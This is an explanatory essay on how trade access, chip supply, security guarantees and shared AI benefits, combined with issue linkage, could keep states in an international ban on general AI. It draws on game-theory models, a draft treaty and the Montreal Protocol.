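# Trade, chips, security guarantees and shared benefits as reasons to stay in a ban on general AI

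## What a general AI ban asks of states and what they could be offered

A general AI ban is an international agreement, with no fixed end date, not to build general AI. General AI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. States could still build and use tool AI, which is limited to specific tasks under human direction, such as steering a car or reading medical scans. No such agreement exists, so claims about how states would behave under one rest on formal models, draft treaties and analogies with other agreements, chiefly those on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate.

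A ban on general AI would have to hold for decades, and the gain from breaking it might grow in that time as chips get cheaper and methods improve. One proposed remedy is to offer inducements, which are benefits that a state receives only while it belongs to the ban and complies with it. The state that provides the benefit is the supplier, and the state that receives it is the recipient. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which tied restraint on weapons to access to peaceful nuclear technology.

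### A draft agreement

In November 2025 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wrote an article-by-article draft of what a ban might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is a level beyond general AI. But it would halt progress earlier, before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research, because the group thinks such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. In practice, the draft is close to a general AI ban.

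The United States and China lead the coalition in this design. They are the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The central rule limits training, the computation that turns data into a working model. No party may allow a training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the limit is somewhat below what companies had already done. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept at a site that inspectors monitor.

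Limits on training alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take less than $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and its builder could then train it without permission. So the draft also restricts research that leads toward more capable general models, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

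The drafters acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear real costs. Members also can't know how long the restrictions would last. One possible condition for lifting them is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) has a years-long record of solved problems, and nobody knows when that will happen.

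Diplomacy in late 2026 has produced talks and voluntary accords but no ban. In September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement "focused mainly on self-regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The United States and China have a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue is to cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human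 control of military SI*, and on the same trip Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed France's Paris Call on AI safety, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call is too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The closest thing to a ban is a national bill that Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive in January, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims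 AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Joining and keeping to it

A ban has to pass two tests with each state, and it can pass one while failing the other.

The participation condition is the requirement that belonging to the ban be worth more to a state than its outside option, which is what it can expect if it never joins or if it leaves. The awkward feature of a ban is that much of its value reaches outsiders too. If every other country refrains from building general AI, a state that stayed out is safer as well. Write $S$ for the safety a state enjoys as a member, $S'$ for the safety it would still enjoy outside, $B$ for the inducement and $C$ for everything it gives up by belonging. The condition is then

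$$B + (S - S') > C.$$

If the United States or China left, the ban would probably collapse, so for them $S - S'$ could be very large, provided they believe in the danger. For a middling power whose exit would change little at first, the difference may be close to zero, so the inducement would have to make up for everything it gives up by staying. Those powers matter because, as Scher and colleagues estimate, if only the United States and China halted, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undo the halt, likely in a couple of years.

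The compliance condition is that keeping to the ban must be worth more to a member than breaking it. This is separate from participation, because a government might willingly join and collect every benefit while secretly running a banned project.

Game theorists treat compliance as a repeated game, in which the same states face the same choice each year with no last year in view. The temptation, $T$, is the one-time gain from breaking the ban before others respond. After that the cheater loses an amount $L$ every year, because the others withdraw what they were giving it. The discount factor, $d$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the state puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. Next year's loss therefore counts as $dL$ today, the loss in the year after as $d^2L$, and so on. The whole series adds up to $L$ times $d/(1-d)$, so the state complies if

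$$\frac{d}{1-d}\,L \ge T.$$

Suppose that a breach would bring a state $60 billion at once and cost it $10 billion a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future losses are worth 9 times the annual loss, or $90 billion, so the state complies. With a discount factor of 0.8, they are worth only 4 times the annual loss, or $40 billion, so the state cheats. The treaty is the same in both cases, but the second government cares less about the future, perhaps because it expects to lose office or expects the ban to collapse anyway. Detection matters as much as patience. If the patient government thinks it has a 50% chance of never being caught, its expected loss falls to $45 billion and it cheats too.

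The model assumes that after a breach the other states can still take something away, year after year, which suits trade disputes better than general AI. A breakout is a member's attempt, secret or open, to build what the ban forbids before others can respond, and a state whose breakout succeeded might be too powerful to punish. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, everyone might be dead, including that state's government. In either case $L$ is roughly zero once the attempt succeeds, and no inducement is large enough. Inducements can then only work earlier, on a government considering an attempt that takes time and may fail, and during which it would lose the benefits. How long the attempt takes and how soon others notice it probably matter more here than the size of the benefit.

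### Four things to offer

Trade access is the broadest inducement, with members selling into each other's markets on better terms than outsiders do. Emmanuel Macron has argued for the same mechanism. He told the Barbados summit in a video message that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Those principles fall far short of a ban, and no such scheme is in force.

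Access to AI chips is a narrower offer. The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated, and governments already control who gets them. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA. The stated purpose is to keep an American advantage. Under a ban, a supplier would sell chips on condition that the buyer used them only for permitted work.

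A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state or to refrain from attacking it. It suits a government that wants general AI mainly because it fears a rival, and cheap chips or lower tariffs may do nothing to reduce that fear.

The last of the four is a share in what tool AI produces, which could be access to the systems, computing power to run them, or income. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, along with security, as ways to encourage participation. States are asking for something similar independently of any ban. Xinhua reported that participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Such a pool would give a country a reason to stay in the ban only if the country would lose access for building what the ban forbids.

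Inducements and threats both make leaving worse than staying, and $L$ in the formula is the same either way. They differ when compared with what the state would have had if nobody had ever proposed the ban. Chips that a country could never have bought are a benefit when it gets them for joining, whereas sanctions take away something it already had. By this standard, some offers are less generous than they look. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country with large data centres today would therefore lose them by refusing to join, so what it gets for joining is partly permission to keep its own property.

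A supplier pays for an inducement every year that it works, whereas a successful threat costs little because nobody has to carry it out. This favours threats, but the ban also needs members to let inspectors into their data centres and make researchers available for interviews, and a government that joined under duress will plausibly cooperate as little as it can.

Some governments might also want the ban because they fear what general AI would do. The safety it brings isn't an inducement to stay, since a state that leaves still shares in that safety, except to the extent that its leaving undermines the ban. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on this fear. They expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the risks better, with benefits as encouragement and economic sanctions where stronger incentives prove necessary. They also point out that a state could support a halt without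 believing that AI threatens extinction, for example because it worries about mass unemployment or war.

### The case for inducements, in five premises

The argument that inducements could hold states in a general AI ban needs all of the following to be true:

1. Members value the benefit more than what they give up.
2. Suppliers can deny the benefit to outsiders.
3. Suppliers will keep providing it.
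4. Receiving it does not make breakout much easier.
5. All this stays true for decades.

An inducement that falls short on one of these could not sustain the ban by itself, but it may still be worth offering. It might bring in a hesitant state for ten years, or persuade a government that was already worried to join.

Nobody knows what general AI would be worth to the state that built it, so it is hard to judge whether members value the benefit enough. For most countries the sacrifice is probably modest, since they have no prospect of building it soon. The United States and China would give up the most, and they are also the most likely suppliers of the benefits, so it is unclear who would compensate them. They could offer each other benefits, such as American chips in return for Chinese restraint. But Scher and colleagues rely on fear of the technology to bring those two countries in, and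 they concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

Denying outsiders a benefit looks feasible when the benefit is chips, and much less feasible when it is something people can copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work), no coalition can take them back. A benefit that a state would keep after leaving adds nothing to $L$.

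The draft has members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, fund the coalition's regular budget. Either could tire of paying, or withhold the benefits during an unrelated dispute. A state that expects to lose the benefits even if it complies will value the offer less from the start and have less to lose by cheating.

The premise about breakout weakens the case for the most attractive inducements. A data centre that runs permitted programs can train forbidden ones if its owner expels the inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving AI chips in existence shortens the time a breakout would take. If the world dismantled its chips and the industry that makes them, they write, a country might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. They keep the chips anyway for their safe uses, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the ban. A coalition that rewarded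 membership with more chips would give members more to lose by cheating, but would also increase the temptation to cheat.

Inducements can also decay, meaning that their power to keep a state in weakens over time, even if no one withdraws anything. The patient government in the example above stays in because leaving would bring a gain of $60 billion but a loss it weighs at $90 billion. If the gain grows by 5% a year and the yearly loss stays at $10 billion, the gain overtakes the loss in the ninth year. If the benefit the government would lose also grows by 5% a year, because tool AI keeps getting more useful or trade keeps expanding, that never happens. A large benefit at signing therefore does rather little to ensure that a state stays in, and a good deal depends on whether what members receive can grow as fast as what they could gain by leaving.

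## Issue linkage and when it adds enforcement power

Offering trade or chips to states that keep to an AI ban is a form of issue linkage, which means making conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time looked like attempts by countries with power in one area to extend it into others. But they also drew on the economics of exchange to argue that linkage can balance the gains from a bargain when cash payments can't.

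Suppose a ban would leave country A worse off by 3 and country B better off by 5, while a tariff cut would leave B worse off by 2 and A better off by 4. If the two were negotiated separately, A would reject the ban and B would reject the tariff cut. If they agree to both, A gains 1 and B gains 3. B could instead pay A to sign the ban. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, considers cash more efficient but notes that governments seldom settle disputes with it. Linkage also makes agreement slower to reach, because it brings in more issues and more parties. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison and Willett had already stressed these transaction costs.

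### Three kinds of linkage

In a 2016 review, the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) sorts the literature the same way. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several issues at once, as A and B did. In enforcement linkage, they punish a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another, for instance by raising tariffs on a member that trained a forbidden model. In participation linkage, they use one issue to get states to join an agreement on another, usually by threatening to bar outsiders from trade.

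Participation linkage bears on the participation condition and enforcement linkage on the compliance condition, so a coalition might need both.

The order in which governments negotiate issues can matter as much as the issues themselves. Conconi describes a model from 2000 in which Brian Copeland compared joint talks on trade and pollution with talks that settle trade first. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods prefer to settle trade first, because free trade commits them to pollute more and so gives them a stronger fallback in the environmental talks. Countries that import those goods prefer to negotiate both issues together. By the same reasoning, a state that wanted AI chips would do better to secure its supply before discussing restraint, and the supplier would do better to insist on one negotiation.

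### Pooling slack

The theory of enforcement linkage comes from the study of cartels. In 1990 Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston asked whether firms that meet in several markets can collude more effectively than firms that meet in one. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001) adapted their model to treaties. In his version, two governments face several issues, each an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both comply than if both cheat. If either government cheats on one issue in a linked treaty, cooperation on all of them ends permanently.

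What linkage makes use of is slack, the amount by which the later loss from cheating exceeds the immediate gain. With $T$ for the temptation, $L$ for the yearly loss and $d$ for the discount factor, as before,

$$\text{slack} = \frac{d}{1-d}\,L - T.$$

An agreement holds on its own if its slack is zero or more. If one has slack to spare and another falls short, linking them can make both hold.

Suppose the same states have both an AI ban and a trade agreement, with invented payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. A loss repeated every year, starting next year, is then worth nine times its annual amount today. Complying with the ban is worth 4 a year to a member. Cheating brings 44 once and then 1 a year, because the ban collapses. The member gains 40 immediately and loses 3 a year afterwards, which is worth 27 today. The gain from cheating exceeds the loss by 13, so the ban fails. Complying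 with the trade agreement is worth 5 a year, while cheating brings 8 once and then 2 a year, so a member that cheats on trade gains 3 immediately and loses the equivalent of 27 today.

| | AI ban | Trade agreement | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying, each year | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Cheating, first year | 44 | 8 | 52 |
| Each year after cheating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Immediate gain | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Later loss, valued today | 27 | 27 | 54 |
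| Slack | −13 | 24 | 11 |

Once the two are linked, a cheater would lose 54 to gain 43, so both agreements hold. Most of the trade loss of 27 wasn't needed to deter a temptation of only 3 on trade, so linkage can use the excess to help enforce the ban without increasing the total loss. Linkage also reduces how patient a government has to be. A government needs a discount factor of about 0.93 to keep to the ban if it isn't linked to trade, but about 0.88 is enough for the linked treaty.

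The gain in the last column is 43 rather than 40 because a state that breaks a linked treaty does best to break all of it. It will lose its trade terms anyway, so it may as well raise its own tariffs, which adds only 3 to the temptation in this example. The linked treaty also has a margin of only 11, which shrinks if general AI becomes worth more or trade becomes worth less.

Having more parties willing to punish a breach would help enforce the ban. *Linkage Politics*, an article, extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to include third parties who punish a breach without a central authority over them. If the member in the example had the same trade agreement with a second partner, and both partners would end their agreements after a breach, the slack would rise from 11 to 35.

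### When linkage adds nothing or does harm

Linking the ban to a trade agreement adds enforcement power only if the trade agreement has slack, meaning that a country would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If breaking it brought 32 at once instead of 8, the gain would be 27, the same as the loss, and the agreement would only just hold. A country that broke both the trade agreement and the ban would then gain 67 and lose 54, so linking them would not deter it.

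Linking an issue to another just like it does not help either. Bernheim and Whinston proved that linkage makes no difference if the parties are alike, the issues are alike and neither issue affects the value of the other. Linkage then raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment in the same proportion. A party that cheated on two bans like the one above would gain 80 and lose 54, so two shortfalls of 13 become one of 26. Tying a general AI ban to a ban on an equally tempting weapon would therefore presumably be useless.

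The result no longer holds if the parties differ. Suppose one government has slack of 20 on AI and falls short by 5 on trade, while the other has slack of 20 on trade and falls short by 5 on AI. Neither agreement survives alone, because one government would break each of them. If they link the two agreements, each government has slack of 15. Spagnolo compares this to opening a market in which each side sells the cooperation that it finds easy to give.

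Linkage can also destroy an agreement that was working. If cheating on AI brought 64 instead of 44, the gain from breaking the linked treaty would be 63 and the loss still 54. The state would then break the whole treaty, whereas a separate trade agreement would have survived. This is probably the most serious objection to linkage for AI, because the value of general AI is so uncertain. A coalition could easily underestimate the gain from cheating and lose its trade along with the ban.

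Conconi reached a similar conclusion in her 2001 study, in which several countries negotiate over trade and cross-border pollution. Making cooperation on one a condition for cooperation on the other is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with those of trade. When complying with the environmental agreement costs a lot, the condition can give a country a reason to stay out of both agreements. A ban on general AI looks closer to this costly case, at least for the leading developers.

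Linkage adds less enforcement power when the issues are complements, which in Spagnolo's terms means that doing well on one makes a further gain on the other more valuable. A promise not to divert imported chips is plausibly a complement of the AI ban, because diverted chips are worth most to a state running a banned project. A state then gains more from cheating on both than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone, and losing both hurts it less than the sum of losing each. If the trade agreement in the example covered chips, and this raised the joint gain from cheating from 43 to 55, the linked treaty would fail.

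An early version of the paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, concluded that linking complements reduces enforcement power. By 2001 Spagnolo had qualified this. Separate treaties don't prevent a government from breaking both on the same day, so if both hold, the states must already be deterring a double breach, and linking the treaties doesn't weaken enforcement. Linking complements does harm only if it stops governments from handing each issue to an independent agency that can't coordinate its cheating with the other. Such delegation may be realistic for interest rates and tariffs, but it seems less so for general AI, since a government that wanted a secret national project would be unlikely to leave the decision to a regulator.

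In the opposite case, the issues are substitutes, meaning that a state that has lost one values the other more. A government caught in an AI race might find a recession especially hard to bear, and losing both the ban and trade would then weigh more than 54. In that case, linkage would add enforcement power as well as pool it. Which case describes AI and trade depends on the trade in question and on the government.

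### Moving enforcement or creating it

The worked example overstates the benefit of linkage because its trade agreement is all or nothing, which leaves 24 units of slack unused. Real governments can set a tariff at any level. If they have already cut tariffs to the lowest level they trust each other to keep, they have no slack left to help enforce the ban, and can create some only by raising tariffs again.

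Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, modeled two identical countries that trade with each other and whose industries pollute. Each government is tempted to set its tariffs too high and its pollution tax too low. Limão compared a regime where countries retaliate against a breach only in the same field, such as by answering a tariff with a tariff, with one where they may retaliate in either field or both.

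If the two policies are independent in the government's calculations, as car tariffs and whaling rules would be, linking them only moves enforcement power from one to the other. The countries get stricter pollution rules but higher tariffs, or lower tariffs but laxer rules, depending on which agreement was closer to its ideal beforehand. In experiments by Phillips and Mason that Limão cites, cooperation similarly rose in one market and fell in the other when players met in both.

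Linkage creates enforcement, so that the countries cooperate more on both issues, if the policies are strategic complements. This means that raising one makes it more worthwhile to raise the other. A state that cheats by raising its tariff then has more reason to keep its pollution tax high, so cheating on both brings less than the sum of cheating on each. (For Spagnolo "complements" means payoffs that reinforce each other, and they make a double breach more tempting. For Limão it means policies that do, and they make it less tempting.)

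Limão finds that tariffs and pollution taxes are strategic complements only if the pollution crosses borders, governments give heavy weight to the harm, and industries that compete with imports have weak lobbies. He infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give pollution little weight. According to Conconi's survey, Josh Ederington found that linked enforcement has no benefit when pollution stays within a country's borders and the punishment is permanent.

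Applying this to AI takes some guesswork. The harm from general AI would cross borders if Scher and colleagues, who drafted the ban described earlier, are right about the danger. It is much less certain that governments give that harm heavy weight. If a ban's training limits are as unrelated to tariffs as whaling rules are, a coalition that links the two gets a stronger ban but less open trade. A government that believed general AI might kill everyone should accept that tradeoff, but its exporters may not. Limão notes that when linkage adds no enforcement power, the people who lose from it may vote it down even though their country as a whole would gain.

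### Whether states would carry out the threat

So far we have assumed that the cheater expects others to punish it. But if the punisher has the same trade payoffs as the cheater, ending the trade agreement also lowers the punisher's payoff by 3 a year, and it can't undo the breach of the ban. Both would gain from restoring trade, so if the cheater offers to do so, a punisher that looks only at the future accepts. A cheater that foresees this has less to fear from punishment.

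Suppose that, in the example, the ban never recovers but trade resumes after five years. The cheater then loses about 38 in present value, less than the 43 it gains. For the threat to deter cheating, the punisher would have to keep trade closed for nine years, which few governments can promise on behalf of their successors.

In 1989, the game theorist Eric van Damme proposed punishments that the punisher would not want to renegotiate, and Spagnolo reports that using them would change little in his model. Under this scheme, the offender must keep its own tariffs low for a while as the other side raises tariffs against it. The punisher has no reason to stop early because it earns more during this period than it would by making peace. However, the scheme works only if the offender wants to be readmitted. A state that had built general AI and no longer needed its old partners would refuse.

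Punishers can also choose measures that do them little harm. Limão recounts that when the European Union's banana policy hurt Ecuador, Ecuador won permission to retaliate by ignoring its intellectual-property obligations towards the EU. This meant it could retaliate without raising the price of its own imports. A small member of an AI ban could retaliate against a large one in a similar way, though copying a cheater's patented inventions seems a weak response to general AI.

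Who sets the penalty also matters. Anesi and Facchini, in *Coercive Trade Policy*, start from evidence that states win concessions less often when they threaten trade measures alone than when they act through an international organisation. In their model, a state that acts alone demands so much that the target refuses, and a trade war follows. An organisation can help even if nobody can directly enforce its rulings. This favours a ban in which a common body sets the penalty for a breach.

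States can also use threats to withdraw cooperation as bargaining tools. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it, and that a state may later threaten to stop cooperating unless the others offer it better terms. A linked treaty creates more opportunities for such threats. A member with a grievance about car tariffs could threaten to leave the AI ban over it, even if it had no interest in building general AI.

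Fearon also finds that patience has a drawback. States that care more about the future are easier to deter from cheating, but they also have more to gain from holding out for better terms, because they will live with the result for longer. States negotiating a ban meant to last for decades therefore have a reason to delay, and adding trade to the negotiation gives them more to hold out for.

### Evidence from military alliances

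The most systematic evidence on whether linkage works comes from Poast (2012), *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, which studied negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Existing data covered only alliances that states had formed, so they couldn't show whether offering trade made agreement more likely. Poast searched diplomatic histories for negotiations that had failed and recorded whether anyone had offered economic cooperation. He then matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not.

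Trade offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because historians probably overlooked some offers made in failed talks. Poast estimated an effect of at most 23 points after accounting for these missed offers.

These figures rest on very few cases. Poast's full collection has 308 negotiations since 1815, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Only 20 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offered trade. When Poast ran a similar test on the years from 1815 to 1859, a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he urges great caution because the sample is so small. He had expected trade offers to do less in those years, since European governments came to accept free-trade treaties only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. If that explains the result, linkage helps only when the recipient wants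 what is offered.

*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests whether linkage helps states keep treaties they have signed. It studies buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Rivals are prone to invade these states, which gives allies strong reasons to abandon them, so their alliances are a hard test of whether promises hold. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded or occupied less often than those with no alliance or alliances without such provisions, and their allies broke the terms opportunistically less often.

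Both studies could overstate what linkage achieved. Governments may have offered trade mainly to partners they already wanted, and matching can correct only for differences that the researcher can measure. A treaty with trade provisions may also have reflected close relations that would have protected the buffer state anyway. The comparison with AI is weaker still, because an ally that breaks its word usually avoids a war, whereas a state that breaks an AI ban might gain a lasting advantage over everyone. Poast's results make it more plausible that trade can win over a hesitant government, but they provide little evidence about a government facing a temptation that large.

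### The case for leaving trade out of AI talks

Some people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI would rather avoid linkage. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for the American think tank Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that officials and technical experts from the two countries should share ways of testing models and of reducing dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They don't want the two sides to exchange concessions, or either side to do anything only because the other does. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models, and they want export controls kept out of the talks.

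MacCarthy and Schonander have practical reasons. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. China would also see pressure over open-source models as a covert attempt to hold back its industry. They prefer the example of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons to want this restraint, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

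The article quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as wanting the dialogue to produce agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. He would still leave export controls out of the talks.

The best reply to MacCarthy and Schonander is that their nuclear example was an easy case. Neither government was much tempted to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so the restraint had slack without linkage to other issues. States can act in parallel wherever the temptation is that weak. A general AI ban would have to hold even when a member would be better off breaking it, and in the worked example the ban alone falls 13 short of what that requires.

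Technical talks could still reduce that shortfall. If they convinced a government that general AI was more dangerous and less useful than it had thought, and its gain from cheating fell from 40 to 27, the ban would hold without any link to trade. That is a good reason to hold such talks first and to keep tariffs and chips out of them while trust is low. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might eventually enter the dialogue. But if the talks went well and the gain from cheating was still too large, more talks would not fix that, and the two governments would have to offer each other something or do without the ban.

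## Trade access and the cost of staying outside

If a coalition brought trade into an AI ban, it could start by restricting trade with states that refuse to join, which is called participation linkage. Economists developed most of the theory for environmental treaties, where a country can free ride by enjoying a safer climate or an intact ozone layer without contributing.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small

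Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce. He concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource a treaty covers.

A state can gain by building general AI even when every state would be better off if none did. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) is about public goods in general, but its numbers can illustrate this problem for a ban. Suppose there are five states, and each one that refrains from building general AI adds 2 to the safety of every state, including itself. A state that builds it gains 5 for itself. Each state gets 10 if all five refrain, but only 5 if all five build. Yet whatever the others do, a state is 3 better off if it builds, because it gains 5 and loses 2.

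With these payoffs, a treaty can keep three members, whether the world has five states or 190. Each member gets 6, compared with 5 if there were no treaty. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to refrain, so they would stop too, and the state that left would end up with 5. Each member therefore stays. A fourth member would leave, because the other three would keep refraining without it and it would get 11 instead of 8.

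### How trade can tip the rest

In 1997 Barrett modelled what happens when members of a treaty refuse to trade with outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg use a simpler version, in which open trade with each partner is worth 3 and trade under mutual tariffs is worth nothing. Members put tariffs on outsiders, outsiders retaliate, and outsiders still trade freely among themselves. Each of the five states then faces these payoffs:

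| Other states that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Once three of the five states have joined the ban, the other two do better to join as well. By joining, the fourth state gets 8 from the safety that four states provide and 9 from trade with three partners, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it gets 5 from general AI, 6 from the safety that the three members provide and 3 from trade with the other outsider, for a total of 14. When all five have joined, each gets 22 and none pays a tariff. With two members or fewer, no other state wants to join and the members would rather leave.

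The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let $n$ be the number of other states, $k$ the number of them that have joined, $v$ the value of open trade with one partner and $g$ the net gain from building general AI, which is 3 here. A state that joins has open trade with $k$ partners, and a state that stays out has it with $n-k$. Joining is better if $vk - v(n-k) > g$, or

$$k > \frac{n}{2} + \frac{g}{2v}.$$

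In the example, this gives a threshold of 2.5, so three other states have to join first. If trade with each partner were worth only 1, the threshold would be 3.5 and all four would have to join first. Since $g$ is positive, the threshold is always more than half of the other states, so the hardest part is getting the first states to join.

Under the formula, if the temptation $g$ grew from 3 to 7, it would take four members instead of three to bring in the last state. If $g$ rose above 12, the value of all a state's trade, no number of members would be enough, and states would leave even a ban that all of them had joined.

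The number of members needed to tip the rest into joining depends heavily on whether outsiders can retaliate. If outsiders had to accept tariffs without responding, and each tariff raised a member's payoff by an extra 0.5 and lowered the outsider's by an extra 1, one member would be enough. But Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries hold back from imposing tariffs only when they expect retaliation.

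### Getting to the threshold

When there is a threshold, two outcomes are stable, either everybody in or nobody in. Barrett and Dannenberg tested which one people reach by having students at two German universities play for cash in groups of five. They used the payoffs above and a second set in which trade was worth 1 per partner. The students saw only coloured cards and tables of payoffs, with no mention of trade or public goods. In some groups, a single vote could link the two issues. In others, linkage needed as many votes as the threshold, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute.

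The difference was largest when trade was worth little. All 20 groups that needed only one vote for linkage tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under the stricter rule, only 40% of groups linked in the first vote, but three quarters had done so by the end, and those groups coordinated successfully. After a failure, the single-vote groups kept failing or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases. Requiring a majority without binding the people who voted for it worked no better than letting one player decide.

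This suggests that tariffs on states outside an AI ban should start only once enough states have ratified it. A state that signs early then risks little, because it has no obligations until enough others have joined. But the students had equal stakes and knew all the payoffs. Governments would have to guess where the threshold lies, and might set it too low if they underestimated what general AI is worth to other states.

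### The Montreal Protocol

The best real example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were common in refrigerators and air conditioners. The protocol limited both production and consumption. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country couldn't meet its limit by moving its factories abroad.

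The protocol banned trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products that contained them. As more countries joined, the market open to the rest shrank until they had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Negotiators had also planned to ban products made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts judged this impractical and members never adopted it.

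As a concession, poor countries started with easier limits, though they had to reach the same end point as everyone else. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund paid for by rich countries also covered their costs of complying. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

Membership in the Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries had phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world had by 2010. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the treaty's trade restrictions on anyone. He thinks the threat was credible because members would have gained from carrying it out, since the restrictions would have kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

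The trade ban's contribution to this is harder to estimate. Wagner (2015), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates when countries ratified the protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he showed that early ratification by some countries led others to ratify, and that the trade restriction was the reason. That fits a tipping point, but the Fund started while countries were still deciding, so money could also have brought in some of the poorer ones.

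Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that side payments on their own have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. Montreal's payments made joining attractive to poor countries, but they also created the problem of how to make rich countries keep paying. By this account, the treaty needed something besides the Fund to sustain cooperation.

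The problem was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to the scientific consensus, the availability of reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and calculations that most countries would gain more than they paid. Some influential states had reason to act even if nobody else did. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make and sell the replacements. In the formula above, $g$ was therefore small, and perhaps negative for some countries. By contrast, nobody has a safe substitute for general AI that would do the same work, and the companies closest to building it would lose the most from a ban.

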